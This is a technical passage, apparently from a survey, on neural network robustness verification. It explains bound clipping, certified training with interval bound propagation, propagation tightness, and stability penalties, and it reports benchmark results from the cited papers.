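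D(β) = (a + βg)·m − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ|rⱼ + c + βh,

where m is the midpoint of the box and rⱼ is its half-width along input j. This function is concave and made of straight pieces, which meet where a coefficient aⱼ + βgⱼ changes sign, at β = −aⱼ/gⱼ. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and takes the first non-negative one after which the slope is no longer positive, or β = 0 if the slope is never positive. The result is the exact constrained minimum. The time needed is proportional to n log n for n inputs, and no gradient steps are involved.

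For example, suppose a hidden neuron has the stored bound z ≥ x1 + 2·x2 + 2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its minimum is −1, so the neuron may be unstable. Now a split adds the constraint 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The bound becomes

D(β) = 2 − |1 − 2β| − |2 − β|.

The slope of D is 3 up to β = ½, then −1 up to β = 2, and −3 after that. D therefore reaches its maximum of 0.5 at β = ½. This new lower bound is positive, so the neuron is now known to be active.

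Zhou and colleagues call this method complete clipping. With several constraints, it uses coordinate ascent, which optimises one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. Every intermediate result is valid, but the method can stop short of the optimum. In the running example, the stored bound on z3 is x1 + 2. After the splits z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the two constraints together imply x1 ≤ 0, so a linear program would give z3 ≤ 2. But each constraint on its own still allows x1 = 1, so changing only one multiplier from 0 doesn't improve the bound. Coordinate ascent therefore stays at z3 ≤ 3, although setting both multipliers to ½ would give z3 ≤ 2.

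This example also shows that reusing stored functions can give looser bounds. After these two splits both ReLUs output 0, so z3 is exactly 0. A new backward pass would find this, but the stored function x1 + 2 still uses the upper lines from before the splits.

Even so, coordinate ascent usually gets close to the optimum. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the commercial solver Gurobi, which they limited to 10 iterations of its linear-programming algorithm. Coordinate ascent took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU and had a mean error of 0.00085. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, and had a mean error of 0.0007.

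### Clipping the input box

Complete clipping still solves a separate problem for each hidden bound. Relaxed clipping saves time by using the constraint to shrink the input box once and then minimising all the stored functions over the smaller box.

To find the new limit for one input, the verifier sets every other input to the value that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy. In the example with 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 0, setting x2 to 1 gives x1 ≥ −0.5. Setting x1 to 1 gives x2 ≥ −2, which is no improvement. The smaller box raises the lower bound on z from −1 to −0.5, but only complete clipping proves the neuron active.

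With a single constraint, this gives the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs. With several, Zhou and colleagues clip the original box with each constraint in parallel and keep the tightest limits. Re-minimising the stored functions took 0.3 seconds in the network where recomputing the hidden bounds took 10 seconds per subproblem.

Relaxed clipping is fast enough to use on every subproblem, and it tightens all the hidden bounds a little. The verifier also applies complete clipping, but when there are many unstable neurons, it does so only for those that score highest under a rule adapted from BaBSR.

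### When clipping saves time

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods with input splitting on three VNN-COMP benchmarks: lsnc (neural controllers), ACAS Xu and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). The table gives the number of subproblems in millions and the total time in seconds. "Reordered" means that the verifier clips each half of the box after a split, rather than the whole box before it. Clipping after the split removes more of the box because there is less room within each half to satisfy the constraint.

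| Method | lsnc | Time | ACAS Xu | Time | nn4sys | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clipping | 142.3 | 115 | 7.15 | 281 | 4.44 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed | 92.4 | 99 | 3.12 | 151 | 2.69 | 1,194 |
| Relaxed, reordered | 66.4 | 98 | 2.56 | 150 | 2.30 | 1,166 |
| Complete | 5.3 | 84 | 1.53 | 169 | 2.14 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems but was fastest only on lsnc. There it needed about a twelfth as many subproblems as reordered relaxed clipping, but each took about 11 times as long, so the total time fell only slightly. On nn4sys, it reduced the number of subproblems by 7 per cent while each took 2.6 times as long. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor guide to whether tighter hidden bounds are worth computing.

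The verifier proved one more property with clipping than without it on ACAS Xu, and the same number on the other two benchmarks.

Clipping made more difference on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove that neural controllers for a simulated drone were stable over large regions, with a limit of three days per problem. Without clipping, the verifier timed out on both drone problems. Relaxed clipping solved the smaller one in 58 hours, and complete clipping solved it in 22. Only complete clipping solved the larger one, in 29 hours.

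The activation-splitting experiments give better evidence about hidden bounds. β-CROWN already includes the split constraints in the last pass, so most of the improvement from clipping should come from the hidden layers. Some may still come from the last pass, because the multipliers there are not fully optimised. The table shows how many properties each version proved. BICCOS extends β-CROWN with constraints that it derives during branch and bound. The last column is an upper limit on the number of properties any verifier could prove.

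| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping added 17 properties to β-CROWN's total of 334 and 19 to BICCOS's 347. The gains are modest but appear on every benchmark. They are about as large with BICCOS as without it, so clipping and BICCOS seem to help with different problems.

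On smaller networks trained on attacked images, clipping often saved time without proving many more images robust. On one CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN proved 45.5 per cent of images robust with or without clipping, but clipping cut the average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. On a digit network, clipping raised β-CROWN's result from 71 to 74 per cent but left BICCOS at 76, half a point below the upper limit.

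## What training on the verified loss does to tightness

The methods so far tighten the bounds of a network that is already trained. Certified training instead changes the weights, which changes both the true ranges and how closely a method that uses little compute can bound them. In its basic form, it minimises a loss that depends on the verifier's output bound. This loss has no term for the hidden bounds, but training still changes them a great deal.

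### The verified loss

For a ten-class classifier, let f₁ to f₉ be the nine score differences that must be positive. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss,

ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−fᵢ(x))).

The verified loss replaces each fᵢ(x) with the lower bound Lᵢ that the verifier proves for the whole input region:

ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ)).

The verified loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss at the worst input in the region, and raising any Lᵢ reduces it. The bounds are functions of the weights, so training can follow the gradient of this loss as usual.

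A small linear network shows how this affects the hidden bounds. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 + b·x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and let the property be f = z1 + z2 + 3.5 > 0. Only b is trainable, and it starts at −1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives z1 a half-width of 2 and z2 a half-width of 1 + |b|, and subtracts both from 3.5:

f ≥ 0.5 − |b|.

The bound starts at −0.5. Its derivative with respect to b is 1, so training raises b until b reaches 0, where the bound is 0.5 and proves the property. The interval for z2 shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], although the loss does not directly penalise the interval's width.

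But the true minimum of f falls from 1.5 to 0.5. With b = −1, the two effects of x2 cancelled, but IBP couldn't account for this. Training removed the cancellation, so f became more sensitive to x2, but IBP now bounds f exactly.

With ReLUs, the sign of the next weight w matters, as it does in backsubstitution. IBP puts the output of a neuron in the last hidden layer between max(0, l) and max(0, u). If w is negative, the lower bound on f contains w·max(0, u), so the gradient lowers u until the neuron is inactive on the whole region. If w is positive, the bound contains w·max(0, l), which gives l no gradient as long as l < 0. A neuron in an earlier layer can also receive gradient through the limits of later neurons.

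### IBP training

Gowal and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the verified loss from IBP. They started with only the ordinary loss and gradually raised the weight of the verified loss to one half. They also increased ε slowly from 0 to a target value, which they found necessary. The target can be larger than the ε used for testing. For example, they trained at 0.2 for digits tested at ε = 0.1.

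Bounding each difference of scores directly, instead of bounding the two scores separately, gave a small but consistent improvement. On a small digit network, IBP training took 3.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier method with a tighter relaxation.

Gowal and colleagues tested whether the IBP bounds had become tight by comparing them with the results of integer programs on the trained networks. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

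| Dataset | ε | IBP bounds | Integer programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.1 | 97.08 | 97.77 |
| Digits | 0.2 | 95.47 | 95.52 |
| Digits | 0.3 | 91.79 | 91.95 |
| Digits | 0.4 | 84.99 | 85.12 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 60.65 | 62.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56 | 32.04 |

IBP verified nearly as many images as the integer programs in most rows, but it fell almost six points short on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That was also the only setting where IBP training did worse than the earlier method. The table counts the images each method verified and doesn't measure the widths of the bounds, so a loose bound is a success if it is still above 0.

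### Learning the dual variables

Training can also use a tighter output bound without solving an optimisation problem for every image. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained two networks together, a predictor and a verifier. The predictor classifies the image, and the verifier takes the predictor's neuron values and the right label and outputs dual variables like ρ in the example from Bunel and colleagues.

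Each training step adjusts the verifier network to tighten the output bound, and adjusts the predictor to improve both its classification and the bound. The verifier network predicts dual variables, and any dual variables give a valid bound, so a poor prediction can only loosen the bound. The hidden bounds still come from IBP, so they change with the predictor's weights, but the verifier network doesn't tighten them for a given predictor.

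Dvijotham and colleagues compared this with setting all the dual variables to 0, which amounts to IBP. When they trained on the verified loss alone, the better of two verifier networks raised certified accuracy from 95.0 to 95.6 per cent on digits at ε = 0.1, from 54.1 to 58.5 per cent on SVHN at ε = 0.01, and from 27.8 to 29.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03.

Later that year, IBP training reached 97.1 per cent on the same digit task without learned dual variables. The two studies used different networks and schedules, and the comparison suggests that these choices affected the result more than the tighter last pass did.

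### Propagation tightness

The example with b showed that a narrower interval and a tighter one are different things. Halving all the weights in a linear network makes every interval at most half as wide, but the IBP bounds are exactly as loose as before relative to the true ranges. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore measure propagation tightness, which is the ratio

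τ = (half-width of the true output range) / (half-width of the IBP bounds).

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is very loose. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and input half-width ε, both half-widths have simple formulas:

τ = |W₂W₁|ε / (|W₂||W₁|ε),

where the division is separate for each output. The numerator multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative effects can cancel. The denominator takes absolute values first, which prevents this.

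With the same first layer as before, b = −1, and two outputs, z1 + z2 and z1 − z2, both matrices have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their product has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the true half-width is 2 for each output. Multiplying the absolute values gives rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so the IBP half-width is 4, and τ = 0.5 for both outputs.

Setting b to 0, as training did, raises τ to 1 for the first output but lowers it to 1/3 for the second. The second output now equals x2, which has a true half-width of 1, but IBP gives 3 because it doesn't cancel the two copies of x1.

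IBP is exact only if, for every input and output, all the paths between them have effects of the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that this condition is very restrictive. For a network with d inputs and d outputs, if no weight and no entry of the product of the weight matrices is zero, the signs of only 2d − 1 of the product's d² entries can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. They use this to explain why networks with tight IBP bounds tend to classify less accurately.

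For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues use a local version of τ. At a given input, they replace each active ReLU with the identity and each inactive one with 0, which leaves a linear network. The local τ is exact for regions so small that no neuron changes phase. They checked it against integer programs on a small three-layer network for classifying digits. The error was at most about 0.5 per cent for ε up to 0.05, the value used in training, and 2.2 per cent at 0.1.

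τ is computed for the outputs, so it measures the looseness accumulated over all the layers and does not show which hidden bounds caused it.

### Tightness before and after training

At the start of training, IBP bounds are very loose. Mao and colleagues prove that for two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and d neurons between them, the ratio of the average half-widths, τ, is about √(π/(2d)). This is because a sum of d terms with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. With 500 neurons, τ is about 0.056, and rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

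The upper limit on τ shrinks exponentially with depth, because each further pair of layers multiplies it by another such factor. With four linear layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, τ is at most about 0.003. ReLU networks showed the same pattern in experiments. Such loose bounds make the verified loss a poor guide early in training, which may be why IBP training needs to start with a small ε.

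Mao and colleagues also prove that lowering the part of the IBP loss caused by the input range tends to raise τ. The proof covers linear networks under restrictive conditions, including that τ is the same for every input-output pair, so the experiments are more informative about real networks.

They compared several training methods on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack and computes no bounds. COLT trains with a tighter relaxation than IBP and uses no IBP bounds. IBP-R adds a weak penalty from IBP to adversarial training. SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP to a small box around the input it finds. This box has half-width λε, with λ between 0 and 1, so the loss is no longer a sound bound for the whole region.

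| Training | ε | τ | Classified correctly | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
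| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, which may have used different verifiers. Even so, the results differ clearly between the two radii. The network with the tightest IBP bounds had the lowest certified accuracy at 2/255, while the two networks with τ above 0.9 had the highest certified accuracies at 8/255.

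The abstract states that methods not based on IBP do not increase tightness. This is true of adversarial training. COLT's tightness values, however, are eight or nine times as high as those of adversarial training, though still far below IBP's.

The size of the box propagated through IBP affected τ more than the property's ε did. When Mao and colleagues trained SABR with different combinations of λ and ε, networks with the same λε had similar tightness. At ε = 2/255, lowering λ from 1 improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5.

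Widening the network also raised certified accuracy while loosening the bounds somewhat. With IBP training on digits at ε = 0.1, making a fully connected network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 67.7 to 79.9 per cent, while τ fell from 0.871 to 0.803. In Mao and colleagues' results for convolutional networks, extra width improved certified accuracy in every setting except IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it fell from 34.17 to 33.98 per cent, although they report an improvement in all settings.

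On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images rose with network depth up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which Mao and colleagues took as a sign that the deeper networks needed stronger restrictions on their weights.

### Robust networks with loose IBP bounds

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) have since tested more certified training methods under the same conditions in their benchmark, *CTBENCH*. They tuned each method and checked the networks with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. One of the best methods was MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The second column of results is accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on the certified accuracy in the third.

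| Training | ε | Classified correctly | No attack succeeded | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
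| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

("About 0" means that MN-BaB proved none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each.)

At 2/255, the verifier could decide almost every image for the IBP network, so the last two columns differ by only 0.1 points. The gap for MTL-IBP was 3.3 points, but its certified accuracy was still higher because the network was robust on many more images. The adversarially trained network resisted attack on the most images, but the verifier could prove robustness for almost none. Certified training therefore has to make the network just tight enough for the verifier, and a complete verifier needs much less tightness than IBP does.

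*CTBENCH* also compares certified accuracy with propagation tightness across methods. At the smaller radius for each dataset (0.1 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10), lower tightness always went with higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had tightness close to 0. At the larger radii (0.3 and 8/255), there was no such clear pattern. All the networks had much higher tightness, and networks with similar tightness could differ clearly in certified accuracy.

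The CIFAR-10 result at 2/255 is stronger evidence for low tightness than the digits result at 0.1, because certified accuracy varied more, from 56.0 to 64.4 per cent. On digits, all six certified methods scored between 98.2 and 98.5 per cent, so small differences between training runs could change their order.

A network can also have low propagation tightness without having many unstable neurons. On digits at 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training, and the other certified methods also left fewer than adversarial training did. These counts come from random inputs, so they may miss some unstable neurons. Part of the reduction comes from neurons becoming inactive, as the gradient for negative weights would suggest. In the same setting, MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did, but classified and certified more images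 correctly.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

IBP bounds are very loose before training, yet using a tighter relaxation for the verified loss often produces worse networks. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained digit classifiers at ε = 0.3 with five relaxations, using each one for both training and verification.

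hBox combines intervals for unstable ReLUs with exact linear expressions for everything else. CROWN-IBP (R) combines IBP for the hidden bounds with CROWN for the last pass. DeepZ uses the same lines as Fast-Lin. The tightness score in the table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε on an ordinary, already trained network. It compares relaxations on one fixed network, so it has no direct relation to τ.

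| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified, convolutional | Certified, fully connected | Continuous | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | no | high |

The tighter relaxations do worse because training fails to find good networks, even though they exist. hBox is at least as tight as IBP on every network, so the best network for hBox must have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best one for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

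The first is continuity, which CROWN's bound lacks because its fixed rule switches the slope of the lower line from 0 to 1 when the midpoint of a neuron's interval crosses zero. Suppose z = x + w, with x between −1 and 1, and f = ReLU(z) + 1. The true minimum of f is 1 for every w up to 1. At w = −0.1, the rule selects slope 0 and CROWN proves f ≥ 1. At w = 0.1, it selects slope 1 and proves only f ≥ 0.1. A training step can cross this jump because the bound's gradient at w = −0.1 is 0 and does not reflect it.

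Optimising the slope would remove the jump here, because slope 0 gives the exact bound on both sides. None of the five relaxations optimises the slope, so the experiment doesn't show whether α-CROWN would have the same problem in training.

The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the output bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues move the first layer's weights by a distance δ and keep the rest fixed. With IBP, the output bound is piecewise linear in δ. With CROWN, the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), is a ratio of two functions of δ. Later layers combine many such ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials, which can have many local optima.

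They define sensitivity by an upper limit on the degree of these polynomials. For three linear layers with 100 neurons each, the limit is 1 for IBP, 20,100 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 60,000 for CROWN and DeepZ. These are worst-case figures, and a high degree doesn't matter much if the coefficients are small. In one test, though, DeepZ gave a tighter bound than IBP at every δ, but gradient steps got stuck at a poor local optimum with DeepZ and reached a higher bound with IBP.

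With only five relaxations, other explanations could also fit the results. In the clearest test, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP in several ways. One version, which was continuous, widened every interval by a constant on each side. The others were always tighter because they widened the intervals less, but they had jumps. With a constant of 1, the continuous version certified 80.0 per cent of digits, compared with 81.8 per cent for the version with the fewest jumps and 57.0 per cent for the one with the most. The benefit of extra tightness therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many.

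### Smoothing the loss

If the problem is the optimisation, a better optimiser might make tighter relaxations useful in training. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. They ask which functions a ReLU network can compute so that a relaxation gives exact output bounds on every input box.

For functions of one variable, IBP can be exact for every monotone piecewise linear function, but not for |x|. CROWN's lines and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex piecewise linear function. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with these relaxations could therefore find better networks if the optimisation problems were solved.

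The advantage of tighter relaxations over IBP is less clear for functions of several variables. Even the triangle relaxation can't be exact on every network input box for a function as simple as max(x1, x2). An earlier theorem also shows that suitable networks can approximate any continuous function with IBP bounds arbitrarily close to exact, so IBP's limits may matter little in practice.

In *Overcoming the Paradox of Certified Training with Gaussian Smoothing* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues proposed Gaussian loss smoothing, which removes the jumps by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. In the example with w, the gradient of CROWN's bound at w = 0.1 is 1, which points away from the nearby jump. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient of the averaged bound is about −1.6, which points towards the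 side where the bound is exact.

To get this result, one has to compare the bound itself at many random weights, which takes much more computation than averaging the ordinary gradients. Averaging them would not work, because none of them reflects the jump.

According to *CTBENCH*, IBP was still the most effective relaxation for training in 2025 despite this work, but plain IBP did not have the best results in every setting. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the last pass but keeps IBP's hidden bounds, had a higher certified accuracy than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.1 against 56.0 per cent) and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255 (22.1 against 19.8 per cent). Its accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.6 against 35.3 per cent). MTL-IBP, whose loss combines attacks with IBP bounds, did better than both in all three settings.

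## Training terms that make a complete verifier's work easier

As the results for MTL-IBP showed, a complete verifier can work with loose interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds, but it needs few enough unstable neurons for its search to finish. Several earlier methods trained for this by adding an explicit tightness term to the adversarial loss:

loss at an attacked input + ρ · (sum of a penalty on l and u over the hidden neurons).

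The weight ρ sets the strength of the term. Its gradient reaches unstable neurons directly, whether or not their bounds affect the output bound.

### Three penalties on an unstable neuron

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, wanted to reward neurons whose limits l and u have the same sign. The product of the two signs would measure this exactly, but it gives no useful gradient. They therefore used a smooth substitute, the ReLU stability loss:

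−tanh(1 + u·l).

COLT (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020, *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*) penalises the area between the two parallel lines of Fast-Lin's relaxation, |l|u, for each unstable neuron. IBP-R (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022, *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*) penalises the area of the triangle relaxation, |l|u/2. Both penalties are zero for a stable neuron.

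| Interval | ReLU stability loss | COLT | IBP-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−3, 3] | 1.00 | 9 | 4.5 |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [−0.1, 1] | −0.72 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| [0, 1] | −0.76 | 0 | 0 |

For the interval [−1, 1], the stability loss has derivatives of −1 in l and 1 in u, so training pushes both limits towards zero equally hard. For [−0.1, 1], the derivatives are −0.49 and 0.05, so training pushes almost entirely on l, which needs to rise by only 0.1 to make the neuron always active. IBP-R's derivatives are −0.5 and 0.5 for the first interval and −0.5 and 0.05 for the second, so for the second it also pushes mainly on the limit nearer zero.

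The penalties differ most on wide intervals. For [−3, 3], the stability loss has derivatives of about a millionth, so it has almost no effect on such neurons. The area penalty has derivatives of 1.5 there and acts most strongly on the neurons furthest from stable.

All three formulas also depend on scale. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But this shrinks the interval [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] and reduces IBP-R's penalty from 0.5 to 0.005, although verification is no easier. All three methods use ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and so discourages large outgoing weights.

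### How much the ReLU stability loss adds to ordinary regularisation

Xiao and colleagues added their techniques one at a time to a digit classifier adversarially trained with ε = 0.1. They first applied ℓ1 regularisation, then set very small weights to zero. They then added ReLU pruning, which replaces a neuron with zero if it is active on less than 10 per cent of the training images, and with a linear function if it is inactive on less than 10 per cent. They added the stability loss last. They checked each network with an integer-programming verifier.

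| Training | Classified correctly | Unstable neurons | Proved robust | Solving time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 1,517.9 | 19.00% | 2,970.43 |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505.3 | 82.17% | 21.99 |
| + small weights removed | 98.99% | 502.7 | 89.13% | 11.71 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 278.2 | 91.58% | 6.43 |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 101.0 | 94.33% | 0.49 |

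The steps before the stability loss sped up solving by a factor of about 460, and the stability loss sped it up by a further factor of 13. ℓ1 regularisation alone eliminated about 1,013 unstable neurons, compared with 177 for the stability loss.

However, the factor of 460 depends heavily on the time limit, which was an hour per image for the first network, tested on only 100 images, and 120 seconds for the others. With a 120-second limit, the first network's average time could not have exceeded 120 seconds, so the factor would have been at most 19.

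The factor of 13 also excludes the time spent before solving, when the verifier uses linear programs to bound the hidden neurons and builds the integer program. This preparation took 9.61 seconds per image without the stability loss and 4.98 with it. With preparation included, verification time fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds per image, about a threefold speedup.

Xiao and colleagues made the same comparison in five settings. Each cell in the table gives the result without the stability loss, then with it. The upper limit is the smaller of two shares, the share of images for which the attack found no counterexample and the share for which the verifier found none. The total time includes bounding and building.

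| Setting | Classified correctly (%) | Proved robust (%) | Upper limit (%) | Total time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.94, 98.68 | 91.58, 94.33 | 94.45, 94.38 | 16.0, 5.5 |
| Digits, 0.2 | 98.40, 98.10 | 86.45, 89.79 | 90.71, 89.98 | 16.6, 5.6 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.75, 97.33 | 77.99, 80.68 | 83.83, 81.70 | 16.9, 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64, 61.12 | 45.53, 45.93 | 50.23, 47.79 | 88.2, 66.1 |
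| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69, 40.45 | 7.09, 20.27 | 31.28, 22.74 | 156.2, 61.2 |

In every setting, the verifier proved more images robust when the network was trained with the stability loss, but the upper limit on the share of robust images fell. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained without the loss is robust on between 7 and 31 per cent of images, and the network trained with it on between 20 and 23 per cent. The loss clearly helped this verifier within its time limit, but a faster verifier might prove more images robust on the network trained without it.

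The tuning also favours the stability loss. Xiao and colleagues chose the strongest ℓ1 regularisation that didn't reduce accuracy, but let the stability loss reduce it by 0.3 to 0.4 points on digits and 3.5 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. A fairer control would have allowed the same drop in accuracy from stronger ℓ1 regularisation or more pruning.

The benefit also depended on which bounds the penalty used. For the results above, Xiao and colleagues used a tighter version of IBP that keeps the linear expressions of neurons known to be active. For example, if two active neurons compute x + 2 and −x + 2 for x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 4. Ordinary IBP bounds it within [3, 5], while the tighter version gives exactly 4.

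With ordinary IBP in the penalty, the stability loss still worked on digits at 0.1, where the verifier proved 94.32 per cent of images robust. But the verifier proved 85.54 per cent at 0.2 and only 76.70 per cent at 0.3, both lower than without the stability loss. This may be because, with looser bounds, the loss also penalises neurons that are already stable, which restricts the weights for no benefit.

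### COLT's area penalty

COLT combines the area penalty with a different kind of adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues describe its stages:

1. Train the whole network on attacked images, with an area penalty on the first hidden layer.
2. Freeze the first layer's weights and relax the outputs that it can produce. Let the attack choose any point in this relaxed region, and train the remaining layers to classify that point correctly. The area penalty now applies to the second hidden layer.
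3. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

The attack can therefore reach hidden values that no image produces, such as y1 = y2 = 1.5 in the running example. If the later layers still classify such points correctly, the loose relaxation does less harm during verification.

The earlier layers are frozen, so at each stage the area penalty changes only the weights of the layer it covers. Balunovic and Vechev choose the penalty's coefficient for the first stage, reduce it at later stages, and set it to zero at the last.

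On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original COLT network had a certified accuracy of 60.5 per cent, about 15 points above Xiao and colleagues' network with the stability loss, and it also classified far more images correctly. The difference can't be attributed to the area formula alone, because COLT also used relaxed attacks and a different network and verifier. Verification was still slow, and certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to Balunovic and Vechev's code page.

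### IBP-R and attacks on enlarged regions

IBP-R trains all the layers at once and applies the area penalty to all of them. The attack searches a larger box than the verifier will check, with a half-width of 2.1ε for ε = 2/255 and 1.7ε for ε = 8/255. The penalty uses IBP bounds for the same larger box. The larger attack region is meant to give the network a margin of robustness, so that the output bound can be positive even when it is somewhat loose, while the penalty tightens the relaxation.

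De Palma and colleagues compared IBP-R with their faster implementation of COLT, using a verifier based on β-CROWN that was given half an hour per image. They also tried "masking", which drops the penalty for an image if the attack succeeds on it, since tight bounds can't help prove a false property. The table gives averages over three training runs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training | ε | Classified correctly | No attack succeeded | Certified | Training time (hours) |
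| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.37 | 65.66 | 61.88 | 8.5 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.19 | 66.39 | 61.97 | 2.6 |
| IBP-R, masked | 2/255 | 78.22 | 66.28 | 61.69 | 2.7 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.94 | 31.68 | 28.73 | 2.9 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.43 | 31.89 | 27.87 | 1.6 |
| IBP-R, masked | 8/255 | 52.74 | 32.78 | 27.55 | 1.6 |

At 2/255, the differences in certified accuracy were about as large as the variation between runs, so COLT's stages and tighter relaxation brought no clear advantage over IBP-R, a simpler method with IBP bounds. At 8/255, COLT was about one point ahead. De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R on the test images, as they say earlier work commonly did, but ran COLT with its original settings.

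Neither method appears in the table without its area penalty, so the results don't separate the penalty's effect from that of the unusual attacks. Masking comes closest to testing the penalty alone. At 2/255, about a third of the test images fail even under attacks on the smaller box, so masking probably removed the penalty from many training images, yet certified accuracy fell by only 0.28 points. The penalty still applied to the images where a proof was possible, so the small drop doesn't show that it is useless.

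The area penalty also weights all neurons equally, although some affect the output bound more than others. De Palma and colleagues account for this in the branching rule they use to verify the trained network. The rule scores each neuron by multiplying the upper line's height at zero, |l|u/(u − l), by the neuron's coefficient in backsubstitution, then splits the neuron with the highest score. The height is 0.5 for a neuron with bounds [−1, 1] and 0.09 for one with bounds [−0.1, 1], but a large enough coefficient can give the second neuron the higher score. On the 2/255 network, this rule reduced the average verification time to 113 seconds, from 128 seconds with FSB.

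### Stability without computing bounds

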